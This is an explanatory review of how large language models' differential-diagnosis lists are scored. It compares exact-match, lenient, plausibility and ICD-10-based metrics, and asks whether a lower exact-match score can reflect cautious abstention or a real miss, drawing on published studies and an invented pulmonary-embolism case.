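# Can a language model's lower exact-match score in diagnosis be read as safe behaviour?

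## What do exact-match and lenient scores measure?

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Large language models can now write one from a plain description of the case. Researchers who grade these lists mostly check whether they include the correct diagnosis. A model can do poorly on that check and still produce lists that look sensible to a doctor. Some readers attribute the low score to caution, while others think the model simply missed the diagnosis.

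### What the list is for

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an American report on diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers information, forms a working diagnosis of one or more conditions, then gathers more information and narrows the list. Once one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs. Treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain, as long as uncertainty is low enough for a good decision, and the patient's response provides further information. So the list mainly helps the clinician decide what to do next.

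A differential diagnosis helps clinicians avoid overlooking the right answer. The trial protocol *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when physicians had never thought of the correct diagnosis and so explained away the evidence that did not fit. Ranking the possible diagnoses then helps the clinician decide where to look first, and they can sensibly be ranked by severity as well as likelihood. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may matter little to the patient's outcome, while missing a less likely but severe one can have grave consequences. A must-not-miss diagnosis is a condition with such consequences, whether or not it is the most likely. In *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical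 Care*, Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) want each hypothesis to include a probability, a mechanism, the consequences of missing it and the tests that would change treatment, in contrast to a "ritualistic list". The usual scores for language models measure only part of this.

### Strict scores

Studies score a model's list of diagnoses against a reference diagnosis, the one they treat as correct. Exact match gives credit only when a diagnosis on the list is the reference diagnosis. Top-k inclusion is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears among the first k entries, so top-1 counts only cases where it ranks first, and top-10 counts cases where it appears anywhere in the first ten.

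Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, tested GPT-4 on 70 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first choice was right in 27 cases (39%), and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 45 (64%).

Studies differ in what they count as "the same diagnosis". *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) tested a Google model on 302 cases from the same journal series. A second language model labelled each diagnosis in the first model's lists as matching the true one or not. By that method, 59% of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Medical specialists who graded the lists found it in 54%.

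In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) compared diagnoses using codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, in which longer codes stand for more specific conditions. An answer more specific than the reference counted as exact, and a vaguer one only as approximate. In the interactive part of the test, where the model had to question the patient and order tests, a correct diagnosis earned credit only if the model had also ordered a relevant investigation. *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists* used a looser rule, giving full credit to anything "sufficiently close" to the final diagnosis. Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage unless they know the matching rule, and some rules reject correct answers.

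### Lenient scores

A lenient score gives a list credit for diagnoses that are related or plausible but not correct. A near miss is a listed diagnosis that is close to the reference diagnosis but not the same.

Several studies share a list quality scale that goes back to Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, who used a five-point version to compare four diagnostic programs that predate language models. Kanjee and colleagues' version runs from 0 to 5 and has no score of 1. They illustrated each score with one of GPT-4's lists:

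| Score | Meaning | True diagnosis | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis is listed | Brain inflammation due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease, ranked first |
| 4 | Something very close | Heart-muscle inflammation due to *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme carditis first, then other causes of heart inflammation |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix* | Mostly skin infections with other bacteria |
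| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Inflammation linked to protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis first, then other brain diseases |
| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease | A fungal infection first, then lupus and others |

To choose between a 2 and a 3, graders have to guess whether an entry would have led someone to the right answer, and they guess differently. Kanjee and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 66% of the lists. The average was as high as 4.2 out of 5 because the 45 lists with the right diagnosis scored 5 by definition. The other 25 must have averaged about 2.8. McDuff and colleagues gave the worst lists 1 instead of 0, which makes averages from the two studies hard to compare.

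For plausibility ratings, a clinician judges more broadly whether a list is reasonable for the patient. McDuff and colleagues had specialists write their own differential first and then rate the other lists for appropriateness (1 to 5) and comprehensiveness (1 to 4). In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, judges rated whole lists as poor, okay, good or excellent. "Poor" covered lists that left out the most important conditions, so this kind of rating can penalise a miss if the judge notices it. The judge may not notice, however. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that a model's output may look fluent and convincing even when the details of the case do not support it.

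Other studies give partial credit by fixed rules. The simplest rules award 2 points for a correct diagnosis, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, 1 point could mean either a nearly correct diagnosis whose error would not have changed treatment or a set of suspected conditions of which only one was right. Many answers can fall into the partly correct category. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, earned full marks on 21 of 47 hospital admission records and zero on 3. One could truthfully report either that it was fully right in 45% of cases or that it was at least partly right in 94%.

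Partial credit can also follow disease categories. ICD-10 is a tree in which chapters divide into sections and sections into single diseases. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) expands both the model's list of diagnoses and the reference list by adding every category above each diagnosis. Precision is the share of the model's expanded set that is also in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that is also in the model's. The final score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A wrong diagnosis therefore earns some credit if it is in the right chapter. *MTDiag* (2026) proposes counting an answer as clinically consistent, rather than wrong, if it names one of the patient's secondary diagnoses.

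The scoring rule can affect a diagnosis score more than the choice of model does. Chiu and colleagues also counted approximate matches, which included accepted alternative diagnoses and codes from the same branch. After the interactive examination, the same top-1 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% under the exact rule and 75% under the approximate one. That 40-point difference is larger than the 19 points between the best and worst of their six models under the exact rule. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap between scoring rules in Portuguese and English cases. All four of its models did much better at recalling some diagnosis from the case's differential than at recalling the reference diagnosis.

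### One patient, four outputs

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department nine days after a knee replacement. She has been short of breath since the morning and has a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her pulse is fast, her blood oxygen is low, and her chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung. The true diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* lists it among the conditions doctors are especially prone to diagnose late or miss.

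Suppose four models respond as follows:

- **Right first:** pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart).
- **Right fourth:** pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis, pulmonary embolism.
- **Three wrong:** pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis.
- **Abstention:** no diagnosis. The output states that the findings do not settle the cause and recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries the same day.

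Abstention means declining to name a diagnosis, or saying the information is insufficient. The advice to scan is an escalation, which means advice to go beyond routine care.

| Score | Right first | Right fourth | Three wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| List quality, 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Plausibility, poor to excellent | Excellent | Good | Poor, or okay if the judge overlooks the omission | No list to rate |
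| ICD-10 credit, reference is the embolism alone | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0 |
| ICD-10 credit, reference is all four conditions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

The ICD-10 figures use Lim and colleagues' formula, with codes taken down to the level of single diseases. Pulmonary embolism expands to three codes: the disease, its section and the chapter on the circulatory system. The three wrong diagnoses expand to eight codes, and only the chapter matches. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1/3, and the score is 0.18. The match comes entirely from heart attack and pericarditis. Pneumonia adds nothing to it, although it is also a lung illness, because ICD-10 files pulmonary embolism under circulation. If the reference is a full list of reasonable candidates, which is how Lim and colleagues apply the formula, the same three wrong diagnoses score 0.89. The formula also ignores order, so the score is the same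 whether the embolism comes first or fourth.

Under exact match, the three wrong diagnoses and the abstention both score zero at every k. But a doctor who acts on the wrong diagnoses may send the woman home with antibiotics, while one who acts on the abstention orders the scan that would show the clot. The lenient scores rate the wrong list higher, because they give credit for related names and the abstention contains no names. As with exact match in this example, *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists* gave 0 both to a wrong list and to a system that produced no list.

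Chiu and colleagues' confidence score comes closer to distinguishing them. It adds up the model's stated confidence in its exact and approximate matches and subtracts its confidence in everything else. Three unmatched diagnoses would score −1, and an empty list would score 0. But if the researchers accept all three diagnoses as reasonable alternatives, the score becomes +1. They also rescale each list's confidences to sum to one, so a model that gives each of its three diagnoses a 10% chance gets the same score as one that gives each 90%. The score therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated diagnoses prove right.

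### The claim and its rivals

The argument for reading a low score as safe behaviour is that a wrong guess and no answer both score zero under exact match, so a model tuned to the metric should always guess. If developers instead trained a model to withhold a diagnosis when the findings don't support one, and to prioritise dangerous conditions over likelier harmless ones on a short list, its exact-match score would fall while its lists remained reasonable. Patients would be better off because their doctors would order the scan before settling on a diagnosis. In that case, the safer behaviour would cause the lower score, and a hospital would be choosing the more dangerous model if it bought the one that scored higher.

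Readers may draw this inference, but none of these studies states it as its thesis. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, come closest. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 of the *New England Journal* puzzles and compared it with Kanjee and colleagues' results for GPT-4, which came from a different but overlapping period. DeepSeek-R1 included the correct diagnosis in 48% of its lists, against 64% for GPT-4, yet the average list quality was 4.2 for both. Chan and colleagues suggest that the lower inclusion may reflect DeepSeek-R1's longer lists, and they count the greater diversity as an advantage, though they do not call it safety. Their explanation is hard to accept, since adding entries to a list can only raise the chance that the right one is there. The equal averages do imply that DeepSeek-R1's lists without the correct diagnosis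 scored higher on average than GPT-4's, at about 3.5 against 2.8.

Caution could produce a result like that. The model would have been able to reach the correct diagnosis, or would have detected that the findings were inconclusive, and would have withheld a diagnosis for that reason. A single abstention does not establish caution, because a model that recommends a scan for every breathless patient would produce the same output. That model would be over-escalating, which means escalating patients who needed only routine care.

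A more ordinary explanation is that the model missed the diagnosis. If so, it never identified pulmonary embolism, and its answers of pneumonia and heart attack look reasonable because similar diseases share symptoms, not because the model showed restraint. The claim that such a list is safe also depends on the clinician treating it as a reason to keep looking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement or contrary evidence, makes that less likely.

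The scoring rule may instead be at fault. If the model wrote "blood clot in the lung" and the rule accepted only "pulmonary embolism", a correct diagnosis scored zero, and that score is not evidence of the model's caution or skill.

One model's score can contain all three. The 16-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 could be any mix of them, and neither the inclusion rate nor the quality average shows which mix it is. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest that graders score diagnostic reasoning, handling of uncertainty and clinical safety separately, and also flag safety-critical errors. They have not yet tested whether graders who use the rubric agree with one another.

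## How can a list score well when the correct diagnosis is missing?

The 0-to-5 quality scale gives up to 4 points for a near miss, so a model can miss the diagnosis more often than another model and still have the same average score if its misses are close enough. This seems to have happened in the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4, and the published figures are detailed enough to check.

### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4

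Chan and colleagues uploaded each of their 100 cases to DeepSeek's website, with reasoning mode on and internet search off, and asked for a final diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Two of the researchers scored the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The GPT-4 figures come from Kanjee and colleagues' study of 70 cases. The P value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models did not really differ.

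| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 35% | 39% | 0.63 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 48% | 64% | 0.036 |
| Average number of entries | 11.9 | 9.0 | below 0.001 |
| Average position of the correct diagnosis, when listed | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Average quality score | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.10 |

The quality average mixes lists that contain the correct diagnosis with lists that don't. If h is the share that contain it, and m is the average score of the rest, then:

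average = 5h + m(1 − h), so m = (average − 5h) ÷ (1 − h)

For DeepSeek-R1, m = (4.2 − 2.40) ÷ 0.52, or about 3.5. For GPT-4, m = (4.2 − 3.21) ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. Rounding can't explain the difference, because if each published 4.2 could be anything between 4.15 and 4.25, m is still between 3.4 and 3.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and between 2.6 and 2.9 for GPT-4. If DeepSeek-R1's misses had scored as low as GPT-4's, its overall average would have been 3.8 instead of 4.2.

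At least 24 of DeepSeek-R1's 52 misses must have scored 4, the highest grade a miss can get, because the misses must have totalled 180 points, 24 more than if each had scored 3. A miss with that grade can still be harmful. Kanjee and colleagues gave a 4 to the list headed by Lyme carditis, but the patient had a *Listeria* infection, and ceftriaxone, a standard drug for severe Lyme carditis, does not work against *Listeria*.

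Chan and colleagues infer greater diversity from the number of entries alone and did not measure how varied the entries were. Their counts also suggest that the extra entries helped little. DeepSeek-R1's final diagnosis was wrong in 65 cases, and the rest of its list contained the correct one in 13 of them (20%). GPT-4's was wrong in 43 cases, and the rest of its shorter list contained the correct one in 18 of them (42%). The two models' final diagnoses were correct at about the same rate, but the rest of DeepSeek-R1's list included a smaller share of the diagnoses its first answer missed. DeepSeek-R1 gave a final diagnosis in all 100 cases, so it never abstained.

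Length may have helped its quality score, though. A grader looks for the closest entry on the list, so twelve entries offer more chances of a near miss than nine. But a longer list can also be less accurate. In an older comparison, *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) ran 75 hospital cases four times each through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 30 different diagnoses per case and GPT-4 about 15, yet GPT-3.5 included the correct one in 48% of cases and GPT-4 in 68%. Some of GPT-3.5's entries were too vague to help. For a patient whose diabetes came from the cancer drug pembrolizumab, it listed side effects of cancer treatment, while GPT-4 named the condition.

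The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is weaker than it looks. The two models were tested on different cases, and the later ones may have been harder. With samples this small, the true gap in how often the lists included the correct diagnosis could be anywhere from about 1 to 31 percentage points. Different teams also graded the two sets of lists. Chan and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 72% of lists, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.565, where 1 is perfect). If they scored near misses about half a point more generously than Kanjee and colleagues did, correcting for that would remove most of DeepSeek-R1's apparent advantage in near misses and put its average below GPT-4's.

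The paper also appears to misprint the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1's quality scores as 0.10. With 48 lists at 5 and an average of 4.2, it cannot be lower than about 0.8. The figure is probably a standard error, which for 100 cases is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation would be 1.0, not far from GPT-4's 1.3. The P value of 0.10 for quality is also odd, because two equal averages should give a value much closer to 1. It may come from a test on ranks, which would be affected by GPT-4's larger share of 5s.

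### Related suggestions that are all wrong

Even more answers count as near misses when closeness is defined more broadly. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models on Complex Multimodal Medical Cases*, Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked three models for five diagnoses in each of 104 hospital cases and coded the answers in ICD-10. GPT-4 listed the correct disease in 31.7% of cases (30.7% in the results table). When a suggestion only had to be in the right ICD-10 chapter, which roughly means the right body system or type of disease, GPT-4 scored 71.2%. Google's Bard went from 27.9% to 65.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 from 30.8% to 66.3%.

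A chapter match means very little here, because five chapters account for 67 of the 104 final diagnoses. A program that ignored the case and gave every patient the same five diseases, one from each of those chapters, would have matched the chapter in 64% of cases.

The suggestions also tended to resemble one another more than they resembled the answer. On average, 2.4 of GPT-4's five suggestions shared a chapter with each other, but only 1.4 shared one with the final diagnosis. The related suggestions were often unrelated to the patient's disease, whether or not the correct diagnosis was elsewhere on the list. Such a list can look well reasoned because its entries are related, and still be about the wrong organ. Chiu, Ko and colleagues suspected that a gap in knowledge or reasoning was the cause. When they submitted the same case again, on average fewer than half of the five diagnoses came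 back, so what looks like a deliberate choice of alternatives is partly chance.

Even a list that contains the correct diagnosis consists mostly of wrong ones, and a reader's overall impression of it depends largely on those. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* re-examined lists that three models wrote in 2023, in which physicians had marked 823 entries as correct and 10,875 as wrong. It used a small language model to measure how predictable each diagnosis was from the text of the case. The correct diagnosis fitted the text better than the average wrong one in about nine lists out of ten, but it did not reliably fit better than the best-fitting wrong one. The measure is crude, since a common disease name is easier to predict than a rare one, but it suggests that a list without the correct diagnosis can still contain one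 that fits the text just as well. The three models are long out of date, but human readers still face this difficulty when they judge a list.

For similar reasons, Shujaat, Riaz and colleagues (2026) treated plausibility as a secondary feature of the output, separate from correctness, in their review of 16 studies of mouth and jaw disease, *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks in Oral and Maxillofacial Pathology*.

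### Rare diseases

A second opinion would catch many of a model's misses if they were random, but fewer if they were concentrated in particular diseases, especially ones that most doctors seldom see.

The largest direct test uses genetic disorders. Diagnostic laboratories already use Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of genetic diseases. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) gave Exomiser and seven language models the same findings from 5,213 published cases, without any genetic results. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. It ranked the right disease in the first ten in 36.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for Exomiser. So in at least a fifth of the cases,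 Exomiser's first ten entries included the right disease and o1-preview's did not, which shows that the findings in those cases were enough to suggest the diagnosis.

Strict matching is unlikely to explain the gap. Software linked 94% of the models' suggestions to a standard catalogue of diseases and their synonyms, and a general disease name counted as correct even when the reference was a numbered subtype.

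The other six models were OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and three medical models, Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and MedFound-176B. Their versions date from December 2023 to early 2025, so the ranking no longer describes the best language models. Several members of the team helped to build Exomiser. The models received lists of standardised findings rather than the narrative a doctor would write, which may suit Exomiser better.

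In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,000 cases from a later version of the same collection and grouped the diseases by how common they are. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million, and less rare otherwise. The table gives the share of cases in which each system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
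|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The team's own matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Exomiser in both groups, so the older tool no longer leads, at least in this test. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Exomiser ranked genes and the models ranked diseases. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy still fell by more than half from the less rare to the ultra-rare diseases. The true fall may be larger, because with reasoning on, the model returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the missing cases were harder.

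The team's own program only scores the overlap between a patient's findings and each disease profile, yet it lost much less accuracy on ultra-rare diseases than the language models did. This may mean that the language models failed to use evidence they were given, but programs of this type can also benefit when the cases and the disease profiles draw on the same publications. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the publication that described the patient had also contributed to the disease's profile. Removing the findings that came only from that publication cut the program's ultra-rare score from 49.4% to the 25.6% in the table, and a stricter correction could take it as low as 5%. Exomiser may have benefited from some of the same overlap in Reese and colleagues' test.

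How well known a disease is could matter as much as how rare it is. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, makes up about a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang, Fu and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%. The models were still less accurate on ultra-rare diseases, but by a factor of two to six instead of nine to twenty-five. The team also cites a conflicting result from another benchmark, RareArena, where accuracy did not decline as diseases became rarer but tracked how often medical papers mention a disease.

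*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies. Models ranked the right disease first in 21.7% of cases in the collection that Reese and colleagues used, and in 52.0% of cases in the RareBench benchmark. Diseases that affect fewer than one person per million made up about half of the classified diseases in the first collection and 29% in RareBench. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to rarity, because models did much worse on another set of case reports with nearly the same share of these diseases as RareBench. That set had one case per disease, while RareBench repeats many of its diseases.

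One system in the review shows the effect of familiarity more directly. After extra training on a set of diseases, it ranked the right one first in 47.6% of new cases of those diseases, but in only 7.0% of cases of diseases outside that set. Systems that could look things up also did better. On Reese and colleagues' collection, most models working alone scored 19% to 24%, while one with access to a database of rare diseases scored 41.4%. These results are easier to explain if the models lacked knowledge of the disease than if they withheld its name. However, Nguyen and colleagues rated every study at high risk of bias, mostly because the models' training data might have included the cases. Their comparison by rarity was also unplanned and used only two results for the harder collection.

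Published case reports are also tidier than hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) extracted rare diseases and patients' findings from real clinical notes and found that models did far worse than earlier studies had reported. Nguyen and colleagues' review lists its result as 19.3% for Llama 3.3 on 145 patients.

### Atypical cases

A model can overlook a disease that isn't rare, perhaps just because the patient resembles someone with a more common illness.

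Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models named three possible diagnoses from the history, then a final one after seeing the examination and test results. Depending on the model, the three initial diagnoses included COPD in 82% to 89% of its cases, and relapsing polychondritis in 14% to 43%. Asking for three diagnoses instead of one made little difference, because the correct diagnosis was never second or third in the COPD cases, and was second or third in only two or three polychondritis cases per model.

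The test results helped considerably with the rare disease. Doubao, the best of the four models, reached 79% on its final diagnoses, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 71%. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors behind the 55 wrong final diagnoses of polychondritis. The most common, with 21 instances, was ignoring a negative finding that should have ruled out a disease. In nine, the model identified a clue to the rare disease but still chose a common one. The comparison covers only two diseases, which also differ in how many organs they affect, so it is weak evidence for any claim about rarity.

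*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how strongly models favour a familiar diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. One case in each pair is typical. The other keeps most of the same text, but a language model has replaced the decisive findings with ones that point to a competing disease. The main measure is how often a model that solved the typical case gives the same diagnosis for the altered one, where that diagnosis is wrong.

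GPT-5 solved 54% of the typical cases. In the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the right one 29% of the time and gave some other answer in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning left out the decisive finding. The models' errors also clustered in the same diseases. Pulmonary embolism, the missed diagnosis in the invented knee-replacement case, was among the worst affected, along with early HIV infection. Both can look like more common conditions such as flu or anxiety.

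An answer that fits most of the patient's story but not the decisive finding would score well under lenient grading. The competing diseases in MedEinst are similar by design, so a grader could easily give the old diagnosis 3 or 4 points. A second model would often make the same mistake, and its agreement would make the answer look better supported than it is.

But the cases are artificial. Chen and colleagues started from a synthetic dataset and kept only patients for whom it listed nearly equal probabilities of the two diseases, so the correct diagnosis may be debatable even in some of the typical cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of them. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

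Newer evidence on reasoning is more favourable to the best models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 17 models in 1,008 evaluations and found errors in 8.8% of them. The most common were stopping the search once one answer seemed good enough, settling on a diagnosis too early, and sticking to a first impression. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 had errors in only 1.7% of their evaluations, and Qwen3 Next 80B in 26.7%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the wrong diagnosis in 43% of the altered MedEinst cases it was given, so a low rate of visible errors doesn't rule out systematic misses. The results may differ partly because the two tests used different cases, but also because reviewers can only mark mistakes that appear in the written reasoning, and they may find none when a model never considers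 the right disease.

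## When does exact match reject a good answer?

Exact match can give a score of zero to a correct answer that uses another name for the disease or describes it more precisely than the reference diagnosis does. It can also give zero to the best answer the findings allow, when the reference is based on a test result that the model was not given. These cases are the strongest argument for lenient scoring, because the strict score in each depends on something other than the model's skill.

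### Synonyms and subtypes

The crudest way to score an answer is to compare its words with those of the reference. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a test from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. They rejected word overlap because it can miss diagnoses that match and match diagnoses that differ. "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" name the same kind of heart attack but share no words. Diagnoses that sound alike can also need different treatment. Bleeding inside the wall of the first part of the aorta, the body's main artery, calls for surgery, while doctors usually treat a tear in the descending part with drugs.

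Other studies therefore compare meanings. The reviewers in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) accepted abbreviations, synonyms and Polish–English equivalents. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) links each diagnosis to standard disease catalogues and combines the result with a language model's judgement.

It is harder to decide whether an answer must name the subtype. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, uses GPT-4o as its judge and tells it to accept "pneumonia" for "community-acquired pneumonia", but not a category as broad as "infection". It also tells the judge to accept "stroke" for "ischemic stroke" (one caused by a blocked artery) unless the answer implies bleeding. That is generous, because the clot-dissolving drugs that treat a blocked artery can kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed. Chiu,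 Pitis and van der Schaar's stricter rule would count "stroke" as only a near miss.

The same judge can be too strict in one case and too lenient in another. Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each predicted diagnosis was correct. For a 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis, coughing fits and severe chest pain, the reference diagnosis was "spontaneous rib fracture". The medical model MedGemma-27B listed "rib fracture", and GPT-4o rejected it. In another case, GPT-4o accepted acute pharyngitis, an inflamed throat, as a match for upper respiratory tract infection. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) gives its judge the common cold as an example of a synonym for that infection, which is a safer match.

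*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight language models with physicians as graders. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores agreed with the physicians' scores 74% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Scores from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians' scores only 28% to 30% of the time. No model matched physicians on all five tasks in the study.

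Wu and colleagues found that their first judge scored answers 0.32 points lower than a physician did on a five-point scale. After they rewrote the instructions and changed the judge model, the average gap shrank to 0.03. But they made the changes to fit one physician's ratings of the same answers, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would do on new answers.

### ICD-10 codes of different lengths

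Comparing diagnosis codes avoids the problem of wording, but exact match can still reject a good answer when one code is more specific than the other. If the reference is I26 (pulmonary embolism) and a model answers I26.99 (pulmonary embolism without acute strain on the heart), the codes differ even though the model identified the disease.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)* show how often this happens. MedSafe-Dx is mainly a safety test, but it also compares each model's diagnoses with the reference codes of 250 synthetic patients. The table sorts GPT-5.2's first diagnoses by how they matched. The case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

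| GPT-5.2's first code, compared with the reference | Share | Cases | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | 17.2% | 43 | Yes |
| Broader code on the same branch | 0.8% | 2 | Yes |
| Narrower code on the same branch | 34.4% | 86 | Yes |
| Different subtype in the same category | 3.6% | 9 | No |
| Different category | 44.0% | 110 | No |

The first three rows add up to 52.4%, three times the exact rate. Nearly all of the difference comes from answers that were more specific than the reference.

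Counting only exact matches would also distort the comparison between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all scored 17.2% on identical codes. When broader and narrower codes also counted as matches, GPT-5.2 scored 52.4%, DeepSeek-V3 40.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 39.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest exact-match score of the eleven models, at 14.1%, but rose to 47.4%, ahead of four of the others. A buyer who looked only at exact matches could reject a model for writing detailed codes.

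The looser rule may be slightly too generous, because it accepts any narrower code without checking the added detail. A model would get full credit for a code that includes a complication the patient doesn't have.

### More than one defensible answer

Many patients have several illnesses, and a hospital record lists them all. Wu and colleagues tell their judge to find the entry that explains the chest pain before grading the answer, so that a model doesn't lose marks for leaving out an unrelated problem. The reference can also be uninformative. The most common main diagnosis in their records, at 7.4%, was "chest pain", so a model that names a specific cause has nothing to match.

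Sometimes a model's first diagnosis is reasonable but wrong. When the first diagnosis did not match the reference, the reviewers in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* recorded whether it matched another condition in the reference differential. Readers can then see how often a model was right and how often it was only reasonable, which they could not tell from a blended score.

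The fairest complaint against exact match is that it can require an answer nobody could have known. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their cases cannot be solved from the record, because the decisive evidence came from another hospital, images only the radiologist saw, or something a doctor noticed at the bedside and did not write down. The discharge diagnosis may also rest on later information, or be wrong. Jiang and colleagues instead propose a rubric for clinical reasoning that judges each inference by whether it is defensible on the evidence available at that point. By that standard, "possible pneumonia or pulmonary embolism, scan today" can be an excellent answer before the scan, whichever disease the scan shows.

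This excuse doesn't cover every failure. The models in Wu and colleagues' test had to request examinations and tests one at a time. When the researchers later gave the same models the whole record at once, the models did better in 55% of the cases they had failed and failed again in the other 45%. In the cases where they did better, the record did contain useful evidence that the models had not requested or had not used well. For example, when models missed a heart attack, they had typically seen about one of the three available results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

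### Credit along the ICD-10 tree

Lim and colleagues designed H-DDx to reward answers that are close but not exact. For a single patient, as in the knee-replacement example, their formula simplifies to:

2 × shared entries ÷ (entries in the model's list + entries in the reference list)

Both lists here include the ICD-10 categories above each diagnosis. For a whole test, the researchers average precision and recall separately over all patients, then combine the two averages.

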